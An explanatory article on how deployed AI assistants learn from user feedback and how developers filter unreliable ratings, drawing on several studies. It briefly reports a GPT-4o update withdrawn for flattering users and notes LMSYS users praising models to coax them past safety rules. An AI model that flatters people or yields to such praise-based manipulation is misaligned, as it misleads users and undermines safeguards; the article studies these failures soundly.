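# Filtering noisy user feedback when deployed AI assistants keep learning

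## How deployed assistants learn from their users

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Developers first train the model on large collections of text and on prepared examples, then deploy it, meaning they open it to users. Users rate answers, correct them, thank the assistant, copy what it wrote or leave halfway through a task. Developers can treat these actions as evidence of which answers were good and train the next version on them.

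*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) points out that a dialogue system has most of its conversations after its training is over, and that these conversations are plentiful, cheap and about the tasks people really bring to it. But users' reactions are often wrong or ambiguous. If a user seems pleased with a bad answer and the developer trains on that reaction, the assistant becomes more likely to give that answer again. This can make an assistant worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it flattered people.

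Web search engines learned from their users long before chatbots did. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes how their engineers treated a click as a relative preference. A person who skips two results and opens the third prefers the third to the two above it, but the click is weak evidence that the third was good. Hancock and colleagues brought the idea to conversation with a "self-feeding" chatbot. A separate network estimated from the recent conversation how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, the system stored the user's next message as an example of how a person would carry on the conversation. Below 0.5, the chatbot said "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the reply. The researchers retrained the chatbot with 60,000 examples of each kind, and it became better at choosing the right reply from 20 candidates. However, their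 users were crowdworkers paid to chat, who had less reason than ordinary customers to ignore the question. Some products now repeat this kind of training throughout the day. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, produces a new version of its Composer model from user interactions every five hours.

### One interaction, from request to update

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plot monthly sales from a spreadsheet, then responds to the plot with "Could you label the y-axis?" The service stores the request, the answer and this reaction in a feedback log. Later, a filter, which may be a simple rule or another model, determines whether each reaction should count, and how much. If the filter accepts this interaction, the interaction becomes a lesson, perhaps that plots should have labelled axes. If the filter cannot interpret the reaction confidently, it can abstain, and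 the assistant learns nothing from the interaction. The developer then updates the assistant with the accepted lessons. Users react to the updated assistant's answers, and the loop repeats.

Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *MemoryBench*. At step t, the system has weights θₜ and an external memory Mₜ. It receives a request qₜ and gives the answer aₜ = f(θₜ, Mₜ, qₜ), to which the user reacts with s(qₜ, aₜ). The feedback log is the set of all earlier reactions, Sₜ₋₁ = {s(q₁, a₁), …, s(qₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)}. Continual learning means using Sₜ₋₁ to choose θₜ and Mₜ so as to minimize the loss on the next request, l(qₜ, aₜ). Filtering is needed because the loss depends on how good the answer is, while the log records only how users reacted to it. An independent check of whether the task was done correctly (the true outcome) would close this gap, but a deployed service often has none.

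Kongsilp built a small version of the loop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters attempts 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated web shop, a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words, and a judge acts as the filter by picking the lessons. At night the system trains on these lessons and some from recent days, and on most mornings it is tested on tasks that it never practises. Cursor's loop has the same parts at a larger scale. Software in the editor turns what programmers do into signals, a data pipeline carries billions of tokens (word fragments) of interaction to the training system, and Cursor adjusts all the model's weights before the next release.

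### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is something a user does to judge an answer. Ai and colleagues divide it into verbal feedback, such as telling the assistant "I said size 9", and action feedback, such as pressing the "like" or "dislike" button. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the user did not mean as a judgement but that a developer can use as a sign of quality. The usual example is pressing "copy". Others are closing the session after reading the answer and starting a new session with a slightly better wording of the same request. "Like" and "copy" are both buttons below an answer, but only "like" expresses an opinion. A user may copy an answer to use it or to show a colleague how bad it was.

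The literature does not use these terms consistently. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call any feedback in a follow-up message "implicit" because nobody asked the user for a rating. They distinguish five types: praise, rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying so with a correction, and asking for missing information. Under the definitions above, praise, complaints and corrections are explicit feedback, while rephrasing is implicit.

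Implicit signals can be much subtler than a click. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers and used their webcams to track where they looked on the screen while reading answers to 1,336 questions. A model predicted the workers' preferences correctly 55% of the time from the text of the answers alone, and 64% of the time when it also had the behavioural data. These signals improved the predictions without requiring anyone to press a button, but few users of an ordinary assistant would agree to webcam eye tracking.

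### Where the learning goes: weights and memory

A lesson can change the assistant in two places. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. There are three common ways to change them.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer takes a request and a good answer to it, and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. The good answer may be one that a user approved or a corrected version of a bad one. Often the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added weights called an adapter, most commonly a LoRA adapter.

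Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of preference training, takes two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. KTO, a related method, needs only a yes or no for each answer, which is closer to the feedback a thumbs button gives.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers itself, and each answer receives a numerical reward. The reward may come directly from user behaviour or from a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers whose rewards were higher than usual.

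An assistant can also keep what it learns in an external memory, a store of text outside the model that the system searches whenever it answers. In the simplest designs that Ai and colleagues tried, the system saves past sessions or single messages as documents, finds those that resemble the new request in wording or meaning, and adds them to the model's input. The model's weights don't change. Mistakes are easier to contain this way, because a wrong lesson in memory affects an answer only when a search retrieves it, and the developer can delete it or restrict it to the user it concerns. A wrong lesson in the weights can affect answers to every user, even on other subjects, and the developer can't remove it by deleting a single entry.

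### On-policy and off-policy learning

Learning is on-policy when the reactions concern the current model's own answers ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model's way of choosing what to do). It is off-policy when the log comes from an earlier version or from a different model. The distinction matters because of how reinforcement learning computes an update. If the model gives answer a to request q with probability π(a|q), and R(q, a) is the reward, the direction in which the weights should move is the average of

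R(q, a) · ∇ log π(a|q)

over the model's answers. Each answer pulls the weights towards making itself more probable, with a force proportional to its reward. The average is correct only if the answers came from the model that is now in training, and after a single update they no longer do. Cursor therefore sends each new version of the model that suggests code out to users before it computes the next step, and needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data.

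Few developers can move that fast, and on-policy learning also means that real users try out every intermediate version. Off-policy logs are cheaper, and researchers can reuse them. Liu and colleagues took two public collections of conversations with older models and had a stronger model write new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints. But a complaint about an old model may describe a fault the current one does not have. A standard correction multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new model's probability for the answer to the old model's. When the two models differ a lot, a few answers get enormous ratios and the estimate becomes unreliable.

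### What the developers say they use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collect material for such logs from their consumer assistants, under different rules. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that the company may train on their ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in.

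Anthropic lets users choose whether it may train on their chats, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safety team. When a user presses a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. If a user declines training, Anthropic ordinarily applies its older retention period of 30 days. It doesn't train on chats from its commercial products by default, but it may use those that a customer reports through the thumbs button.

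According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, Google trains its models on users' chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on. Human reviewers read a subset of these chats, assess the answers and suggest better ones. When the setting is off, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback. It then collects the feedback and the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files, and keeps the reviewed data for up to three years.

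A thumbs press therefore gives each company the surrounding conversation as well as the rating, which can help a filter work out what the user meant. It also skews the data, because among people who have opted out of training, the companies learn almost entirely from those who press the buttons. OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain on these pages how they separate reliable ratings from unreliable ones, though Google at least mentions its human reviewers.

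### Where the noise comes from

Some users know that an answer failed and do not say so. In one of Kongsilp's simulations, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying. The filter gave this reaction the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, and the assistant learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Because Kongsilp designed the shopper, the case shows that politeness can mislead a filter, but not how often real customers behave this way. Careless feedback does similar damage, though its errors are less systematic. People hit the wrong button, or rate a long answer after reading only its first paragraph.

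Other users have aims that the developer does not share. Liu and colleagues compared requests that drew praise with randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare models, the praised requests were of the lowest quality. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers. The praised requests were of the highest quality in WildChat, which records more everyday use.

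Personal taste is a milder problem. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is sincere, but the correction would be wrong for most other people who ask for pasta. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model sort negative feedback from real conversations and found that only 47.9% of it should apply to everyone with the same question. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of the model's judgments. When a large model revised its answers, it resolved 89% of the complaints if it could see the remaining feedback and 70% if it could not. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that user feedback is too noisy to help. However, these resolution rates come from an automated judge that agreed only weakly with human annotators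 on the real conversations, and the gain appeared after a filter had removed about half of the feedback.

Many follow-up messages don't evaluate the previous answer. A user who gets a recipe and then asks for a matching dessert is making a new request. A request to label a plot's y-axis is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite a similar message as a sign that the first answer fell short, but the user may equally well have thought of labels only after seeing the plot.

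Users rarely give explicit feedback, as Chang and colleagues note, and some never react at all. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, complaints were common in later messages, but praise was rare. A log of reactions therefore over-represents annoyed users and long, difficult conversations, and a developer who treats it as a fair sample will misjudge how well the assistant serves everyone else.

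Finally, the filter can misread a clear message. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark which user messages in whole conversations contained feedback. It found 36% of the messages that did, and 61% of the messages it marked actually contained feedback. Two human annotators agreed well on the same task (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the conversations contained most of the information needed to recognize feedback.

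A filter that interprets users' words better can fix that last kind of error, and it could also have caught the polite shopper, who knew there were no shoes. It cannot help when the user is unable to judge the answer. Kongsilp tested this case in a customer-service simulation where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer had no way of knowing this and sincerely thanked it. The filter interpreted such thanks correctly, yet only 20% of the conversations it accepted had ended with the task done. Better interpretation of the customer's words could not have raised that figure much, because the information about whether the task was done was in the database.

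## Measuring how reliable the feedback is

A developer can audit a sample of answers before training starts, even though they cannot check every answer against a database. The audit compares the filter's decisions with better evidence of which answers were good. Its two main measures are the false accept rate, which is the share of bad answers that the filter accepts as good, and lesson precision, which is the share of accepted lessons whose answer was good.

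### Drawing the sample and checking the answers

The developer first divides the feedback log into task types, such as refunds, coding questions and translations, and randomly samples interactions from each. The sample has to include reactions that the filter rejected or abstained on, because the developer cannot tell from the accepted ones alone how many bad answers the filter kept out.

Each sampled answer then needs a verdict that does not depend on the user's reaction. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from feedback after finishing a task, uses a binary signal of whether the database ended in the correct state. In a real deployment, according to the study, the same information could come from a customer confirming that the problem is solved, a later automatic check or a human reviewer. An audit of user feedback can use only the automatic check and the reviewer,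 because the customer's confirmation is part of the feedback being tested.

Where no automatic check exists, experts judge the answers without seeing how the user reacted. At least two experts should judge the same items, so that the developer learns how much to trust them. Raw agreement is a poor guide when nearly all answers are good. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on vague business requests, two experts checked 1,303 answers given by a simulated customer and reached the same verdict on 92.1% of them. One expert approved 95.9% of the answers and the other 90.5%, so they would have agreed about 87% of the time even if each had approved answers at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

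κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it was only 0.385. The percentages imply that at least one expert rejected about 11% of the answers, but both rejected only about 3%. The experts disagreed mostly about which answers were bad, and the false accept rate depends on those answers.

### From counts to lesson precision

Suppose a filter accepts 70% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and either rejects or abstains on the rest. A developer audits 1,000 answers in each of two task types. The assistant is right 90% of the time in one and 20% of the time in the other.

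| Task type | Good, accepted | Good, not accepted | Bad, accepted | Bad, not accepted | False accept rate | Lesson precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant right 90% of the time | 630 | 270 | 5 | 95 | 5% | 99.2% |
| Assistant right 20% of the time | 140 | 60 | 40 | 760 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Both together | 770 | 330 | 45 | 855 | 5% | 94.5% |

If p is the share of good answers, t the share of good answers that the filter accepts and f the false accept rate, then

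lesson precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The filter is equally strict in both task types, but its lessons are worse where the assistant is weak because more of the answers there are bad. The filter multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f, which is 14 here. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 126 to 1 in the strong task type, but only from 1 to 4 to 3.5 to 1 in the weak one. To reach a lesson precision of 95% in the weak task type while still accepting 70% of good answers, the filter would need a false accept rate of about 0.9%. The combined precision of 94.5% does not show that 40 of the 45 bad lessons come from the tasks the assistant most needs to learn.

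Accepted answers are scarce in the weak task type, so a developer may prefer to check equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones. The developer can then measure lesson precision directly from the accepted half, but the false accept rate needs a correction because the filter accepted only 18% of all answers. About 22 of 100 accepted answers and 93 of 100 rejected answers will be bad, so the uncorrected rate is 22/115, or 19%. Weighting the two halves by 18% and 82% brings the estimate back to 5%.

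Small audits also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the filter accepts 5 of 100 bad answers, the 95% confidence interval for the false accept rate is about 2% to 11%, and lesson precision in the weak task type could be from about 61% to 89%. On tasks where the assistant is right 90% of the time, the developer has to check about 1,000 answers to find 100 bad ones.

The false accept rate probably differs between task types too, because users notice some errors more easily than others. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants searched for information with a chatbot, and those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it, although these participants were answering questions rather than giving feedback.

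A developer also needs to know what a published error rate measures. An early version of Kongsilp's filter gave a verdict on 66% of the reactions in a held-out set from real conversations. It got 94% of these verdicts right, with 2.9% false accepts. A verdict counted as right if it matched the dataset's label for the reaction, so these figures measure how well the filter identified what users meant. They could not show that some customers had sincerely thanked an agent for work it had not done.

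### An audit of star ratings at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) audited customer ratings from eBay, which automatically translated English product titles into Spanish and let customers give each translation one to five stars. Of the 69,412 rated titles, half had five stars. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again, their average ratings had no correlation with the customers' (−0.05). The experts also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), so their ratings may have been unreliable too.

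Three other annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each customer's rating. They agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.45), and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of 2,000 ratings, mostly the high ones. The researchers had balanced this sample by rating, but most ratings in the whole log were high, so the share of acceptable ratings there was probably higher. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that some customers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase.

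The researchers then trained a translation model on the log and measured it with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference. The model started at 28.38. Training directly on the star ratings gave 28.19, as did training on randomly reassigned ratings. Training only on five-star translations gave 34.35, but an equally large random selection gave 34.16, and the whole log gave 34.47. The model had learned how eBay's product titles are written, and the stars had contributed almost nothing. A developer testing a filter therefore needs to compare training on the examples it keeps with training on a random selection of the same size.

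Implicit feedback did somewhat better. Kreutzer and colleagues assumed that when a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated product title, a good translation of that title would contain the customer's search words. One customer searched for a bicycle lock using the word "candado", but the title had "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock. During training, the model received a reward for each word that matched the query. Its query-matching score rose from 46% to 68%, compared with 63% for the best models trained without this reward. The feedback therefore added about five points on the same measure that the reward used. BLEU reached 34.52, barely above the 34.39 from training on the same log without the reward. The researchers did not test whether customers found products more easily.

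*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later cited the eBay ratings as a case in which noise prevented any learning. It added that researchers were promoting pairwise preferences for training language models without having measured how reliable those preferences were.

### How often users react in conversation

Chat users seldom rate answers, so researchers also look for feedback in the users' next messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, took the first 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS and removed any that were offensive or not in English. About a third of the remaining conversations (77 of 223) contained feedback. One of the researchers labelled 101 pieces of feedback: 37 rephrased requests, 24 requests for clarification, 31 complaints with or without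 a correction, and 9 expressions of praise. A second annotator agreed reasonably well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.65).

A sample of 100 conversations with the 2019 self-feeding chatbot contained 48 known errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so most errors drew no comment. If a developer treats silence as approval, the false accept rate will be high.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used a language model to find feedback automatically. In the hand-labelled conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. In the whole collection, it found 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. If its precision was the same there, about 75,000 of these would be real feedback, though the researchers consider many of the false positives debatable.

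They also trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred these models to ones with no chat training in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons, but the improvement may have come from training on conversations of any kind. The random selection at eBay shows how large that effect can be.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, and in WildChat 30 of 34 did. From the fifth message on, nearly all did (24 of 25 in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat). These shares are too high to describe ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations were the ones in the 2024 annotations in which the earlier researchers had found feedback. The WildChat sample was random but contained only 34 conversations. Satisfied users also have less reason to send a fifth message.

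Liu and colleagues also asked whether something other than a bad answer could explain the complaints. Refusals could not explain them, because they made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common before complaints, before praise and in a random sample. The user's original request mattered more, at least in LMSYS. An automatic rater checked requests against seven criteria, such as being specific and requiring problem-solving. Random LMSYS requests met 31% of the criteria on average, while those that led to complaints met 23%. In WildChat there was almost no difference. Some LMSYS complaints may therefore follow from vague requests. Developers can learn from such a complaint what the user had wanted, but it doesn't prove that the first answer was poor.

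The praised requests in WildChat had the highest average quality, largely because they scored well on creativity (55%, against 24% for random requests). They were less specific and less technical than random requests. A developer who trains on praise from this log would therefore get many examples of creative writing and fewer of technical questions.

### What training on complaints did

Liu and colleagues tested two ways of learning from these logs. One used KTO to train on polarity alone, meaning whether the reaction was positive or negative. The other used the content of complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to each request that had drawn a complaint, working either from the request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. As a control, they used new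 answers to randomly chosen requests.

The researchers tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are real requests about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers. The results for training on WildChat were:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
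| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions, but on complex ones it did worse than ignoring them. Vicuna's WildBench score dropped about as much with LMSYS logs (4 points) as with WildChat logs, while Mistral's dropped much less (7.5 points instead of 20). With LMSYS logs, only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Using only the feedback's polarity helped Mistral, which started from a very low level, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score with both sets of logs. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which helps with short requests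 but hurts when a request already contains detailed instructions.

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the models in the logs, so the experiment does not show how well an assistant can learn from its users without help from a stronger model. An automatic detector that made many errors identified the complaints, and nobody checked whether they were justified. Both benchmarks used a language model as the judge.

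### The dispute over the evaluation

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that automated judges cannot recognize the improvements that feedback brings. To know which answers were wrong, they took strong answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code, and had a model damage each in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a logical condition. A reviewer checked a sample of the damaged answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong. The model also wrote a short user complaint about each error.

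Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86% of the damaged answers on its own and 96% with a complaint that explained the correction. The much smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 49% to 81% according to the paper's tables, or from 43% to 78% according to its text. With only a complaint that the answer was wrong, the gains shrank to about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. On answers with cause and effect swapped, Gemini did slightly worse with such a complaint than with none. These smaller gains matter for thumbs-down buttons, which provide no more information than a complaint of this kind.

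The researchers then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not see the complaint, choose between the revisions made with and without it. They looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error. For damaged answers, the judge chose that revision 55% of the time when the large model had written it and 81% when the small one had. For real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The same judge had picked the original over the damaged version in at least 96% of cases, so it could spot an error when nothing else differed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more often, and they argue that the judge favors polished writing. A model was also a less accurate judge on questions where it had needed the complaint to fix the error itself (72% correct, against 88% on the others).

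The evidence from the damaged answers is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with them. For the real conversations, they relied on an automated judge that agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers). The judge also assessed whether the revision did what the user asked, not whether it was correct. The researchers had hoped to check the choices between revisions by hand, but their annotators found the long answers too hard to compare.

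The reply explains some of Liu and colleagues' results better than others. In the earlier study, a reward model that saw only the original LMSYS request preferred the answer written with the complaint 19% of the time. That could easily be the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. But when the reward model could also read the complaint, the figure was still only 48%. The reply also makes a prediction about training but does not test it, since its experiments revised answers without training a model. If judges are worst at questions they cannot solve themselves, that might explain why complaints seemed to help on MT-Bench and hurt on WildBench. Testing this would require training models on complaints and then measuring them on complex tasks with outcomes that can be checked, such as whether a program passes its tests.

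### When different signals favour different behaviour

A signal can be accurate and still measure something the developer doesn't want. For *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), Song, Okafuji and colleagues put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give directions. It had six ways of speaking, which combined a slow, normal or fast pace with concise or detailed wording. The robot learned from three signals in separate runs of up to 480 encounters. Depending on the run, an encounter counted as a success if the visitor rated it at least 6 out of 7, if the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye, or if it lasted at least two turns.

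The robot chose its style by Thompson sampling. For each style, the program keeps a probability distribution, Beta(α, β), over the success rate, and adds 1 to α after a success or to β after a failure. Before each encounter, it draws a random value from every distribution and uses the style with the highest value. This way it uses successful styles more often but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

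When the robot learned from visitor ratings, it mostly spoke at normal speed and used the normal, detailed style in half of all encounters. When it learned from polite endings, it favoured the normal, concise style, though two other concise or normal styles did almost as well. When it learned from conversation length, it split its choices mainly between slow, concise speech and fast, detailed speech. The fast, detailed style succeeded in 60% of encounters when judged by length and in none when judged by polite endings. Song and colleagues conclude that no style is best in general, and that operators should choose a signal that matches their goal.

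Their data support this conclusion less firmly than the contrast suggests. In the run that rewarded polite endings, the fast, detailed style got only eight trials because the robot mostly stopped using it after five early failures. In another run, where the robot chose its style at random, the same style reached a polite ending in 35 of 74 encounters, and fast speech did best on all three signals. The researchers set this comparison aside because they had collected it mainly on holidays, when different people visit the mall. However, the robot learned from each signal in only one run, so the days, the visitors and early bad luck may also explain some of the differences between the three learned styles. An operator could separate these causes by recording all three signals for the same encounters and repeating each run.

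## Working out what a user's reaction says about the answer

To build a filter, a developer has to turn each reaction into something a training method can use, such as a grade, a pair of answers or a written rule. One message may contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a user asks for a plot of monthly sales in 2025 and then replies: "December is missing. Could you label the y-axis and make the bars green? Then write an email to go with it. Thanks!" The message contains a correction, two requests for changes, a new task and thanks. If the filter reduces it to "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", the developer learns at most that something was wrong, and the thanks may lead the filter to choose "satisfied" by mistake.

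### From complaints to pairs of answers

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) turned complaints from WildChat into training data for DPO. It used nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from earlier work in which GPT-4 had derived such signs from conversations with thumbs ratings. The signs of satisfaction include gratitude and praise, and the signs of dissatisfaction include asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error and complaining about style. GPT-4o checked every user message for these signs. Its agreement with human annotators was fairly good on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) and weaker on dissatisfaction (0.50), similar to the annotators' agreement with each other.

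GPT-4o detected satisfaction in 5,447 of 148,715 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. Shi and colleagues add the two groups to report feedback in about 12.8% of conversations, but the true share is lower if some conversations contain both. Liu and colleagues had found feedback in 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat, so the amount of feedback found in a log depends heavily on who labels it and what they count.

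To make a training pair from a complaint, the researchers keep the conversation up to the criticized answer. GPT-4o summarizes what the user wanted, for example "concise and direct answers", and writes a new answer with this summary as an instruction. The new answer is labeled as preferred and the criticized answer as rejected. In a second version of the dataset, the model to be trained writes both answers, one with the summary and one without, which avoids training it on another model's text. The researchers also instruct the model that writes the new answer to keep it safe, because some users complain that a model refused to produce something harmful.

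For the sales plot, the summary would probably mention complete months, a labelled axis and green bars, and the preferred answer would have all three. DPO would then make that whole answer more probable. Nothing in the pair indicates that including every month matters to anyone who asks for monthly sales, while green bars are one person's taste.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the new answers followed the users' wishes by comparing the two answers in 500 pairs, with the summary as a checklist. It chose the intended answer in over 70% of the pairs it had written itself, but in only about half of those written by smaller models. Without the checklist, it often chose the answer that ignored the user's wishes. The researchers therefore discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed the check, which left 9,194 to 11,509 pairs per model. They kept all 20,281 of GPT-4o's pairs, even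 though some of those in the sample had failed.

Training on these pairs helped, but the users' feedback may account for only a small part of the gain. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, Phi 3's win rate rose from 24.3% to 34.9% after training on the WildFeedback pairs written by GPT-4o. Training instead on UltraFeedback, which contains no user feedback, raised it to 32.5%. UltraFeedback's prompts come from existing instruction datasets, and GPT-4o chose the better of two answers. For Qwen 2, UltraFeedback did slightly better than WildFeedback (40.6% against 39.4%). When the models wrote their own pairs, WildFeedback did better by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The two datasets also contain different requests, so some of this advantage may come from training on what real users ask rather than from their feedback.

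### Grades of satisfaction

A grade can record how bad an answer was, whereas a preference pair records only that one answer is better than another. Hao Peng and colleagues graded users' follow-up messages in WildChat to make the WildFB dataset, then used it to train a reward model, WildReward. Kongsilp describes the four grades as rejection, correction, positive engagement, and thanks or praise.

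WildReward is an ordinal model, meaning that it treats the levels as ordered. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the formula for its score:

score = 1 + σ(ℓ₁) + σ(ℓ₂) + …

Each ℓ is an output of the network, which the function σ turns into a number between 0 and 1. In models of this type, each number estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction exceeds a certain level. If the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for exceeding the first three levels, the answer scores 2.7. A reward model of this kind can learn that "I said size 9" is milder than "that's not what I asked", whereas a thumbs-down button records both the same way.

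However, the highest level covers both thanks and praise, so an answer gets a high grade when the user thanks the assistant for trying, even if the task failed. The grade also leaves out the reason for a complaint. The message about the sales plot would probably count as a correction, but a model that learned only from the grade would need many other examples to learn that a plot should include every month.

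### A filter that can abstain

Kongsilp used the WildFB grades to build a small filter, called a "feedback sense", for the simulated shopping assistant. The filter is a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and its own LoRA adapter. Kongsilp trained and froze it before the assistant started work, so the assistant can't change how the filter grades it.

The filter receives the user's request, the words of the reaction, and the kind of move the user made next, such as repeating the request or leaving. It does not receive the assistant's answer or the outcome. It therefore cannot notice that a satisfied-sounding shopper left with no shoes. It gives one of five answers:

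| Answer | Meaning | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exactly right | "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | A lesson with full weight |
| 80 | Acceptable | "Ok, that works" | A lesson with half weight |
| 20 | One part was wrong | "I said size 9" | The assistant retries, changing only that part |
| 0 | Wrong | "No, that's not what I asked" | The assistant starts again |
| null | Unclear | "hmm", or silence | Nothing |

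The scale has no 50, so the filter has to score a lukewarm reaction above or below the midpoint, or abstain. A complaint leads to a lesson only indirectly. If the filter rates the assistant's retry as successful, the retry becomes a lesson and also forms a preference pair with the failed attempt.

Each of the filter's five possible answers begins with a different token, so the filter can compute all five probabilities in one step. It takes the highest as its confidence and abstains if that is below a threshold. For example, if it gives 100 a probability of 0.6 and null 0.3, it abstains when the threshold is 0.7. Raising the threshold keeps out more misread complaints but also loses more real approval. For the second version of the filter, Kongsilp tried thresholds on 2,000 reactions kept out of training and chose the lowest one at which the filter read no more than 3% of the negative reactions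 as positive. The 3% limit covers only misread reactions, whereas the false accept rate also depends on how often users react positively to bad answers from the assistant.

A confidence threshold works only if the filter is less confident when it is wrong. The filter's first version was trained on 39,775 WildFB reactions and 5,739 added examples of silence or non-committal replies. It classified both "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" and "I guess that'll do" as full praise, with confidence above 0.9. A threshold high enough to exclude these replies would also have excluded much of the genuine praise.

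For the second version, Kongsilp trained the filter on more varied examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, labelled 110,906 reactions from six public datasets. It also wrote and labelled 4,728 difficult ones, including sarcasm and polite complaints. The larger model was given the assistant's reply, which the filter never receives. The filter was trained to reproduce the larger model's probabilities for all five labels, so that it would also learn which reactions were ambiguous. With a threshold of 0.65, it classified only 30% of held-out reactions and agreed with the larger model on 92% of those.

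The chosen threshold did not guarantee the same error rate on unfamiliar tasks. Kongsilp retrained the filter nine times, leaving out one type of task each time and testing on that type. The filter misclassified between 0.5% and 8.1% of the negative reactions as positive. It did worst on booking and ordering, the type most similar to the shopping it would later handle. A developer who sets a threshold on old conversations therefore needs to recheck it when users bring new kinds of task.

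### Asking first whether the user gave a verdict

The second version still decided only which score a reaction deserved. A warm goodbye after a failure contains friendly words and no complaint, so it looks more like a high score than a low one. Kongsilp therefore had the third version first decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, settling for something, silence and thanks for the effort ("Thank you so much for trying") should not count as clear verdicts. The filter scores a reaction only if it is at least 80% confident that the verdict is clear, and it then needs 70% confidence in the score.

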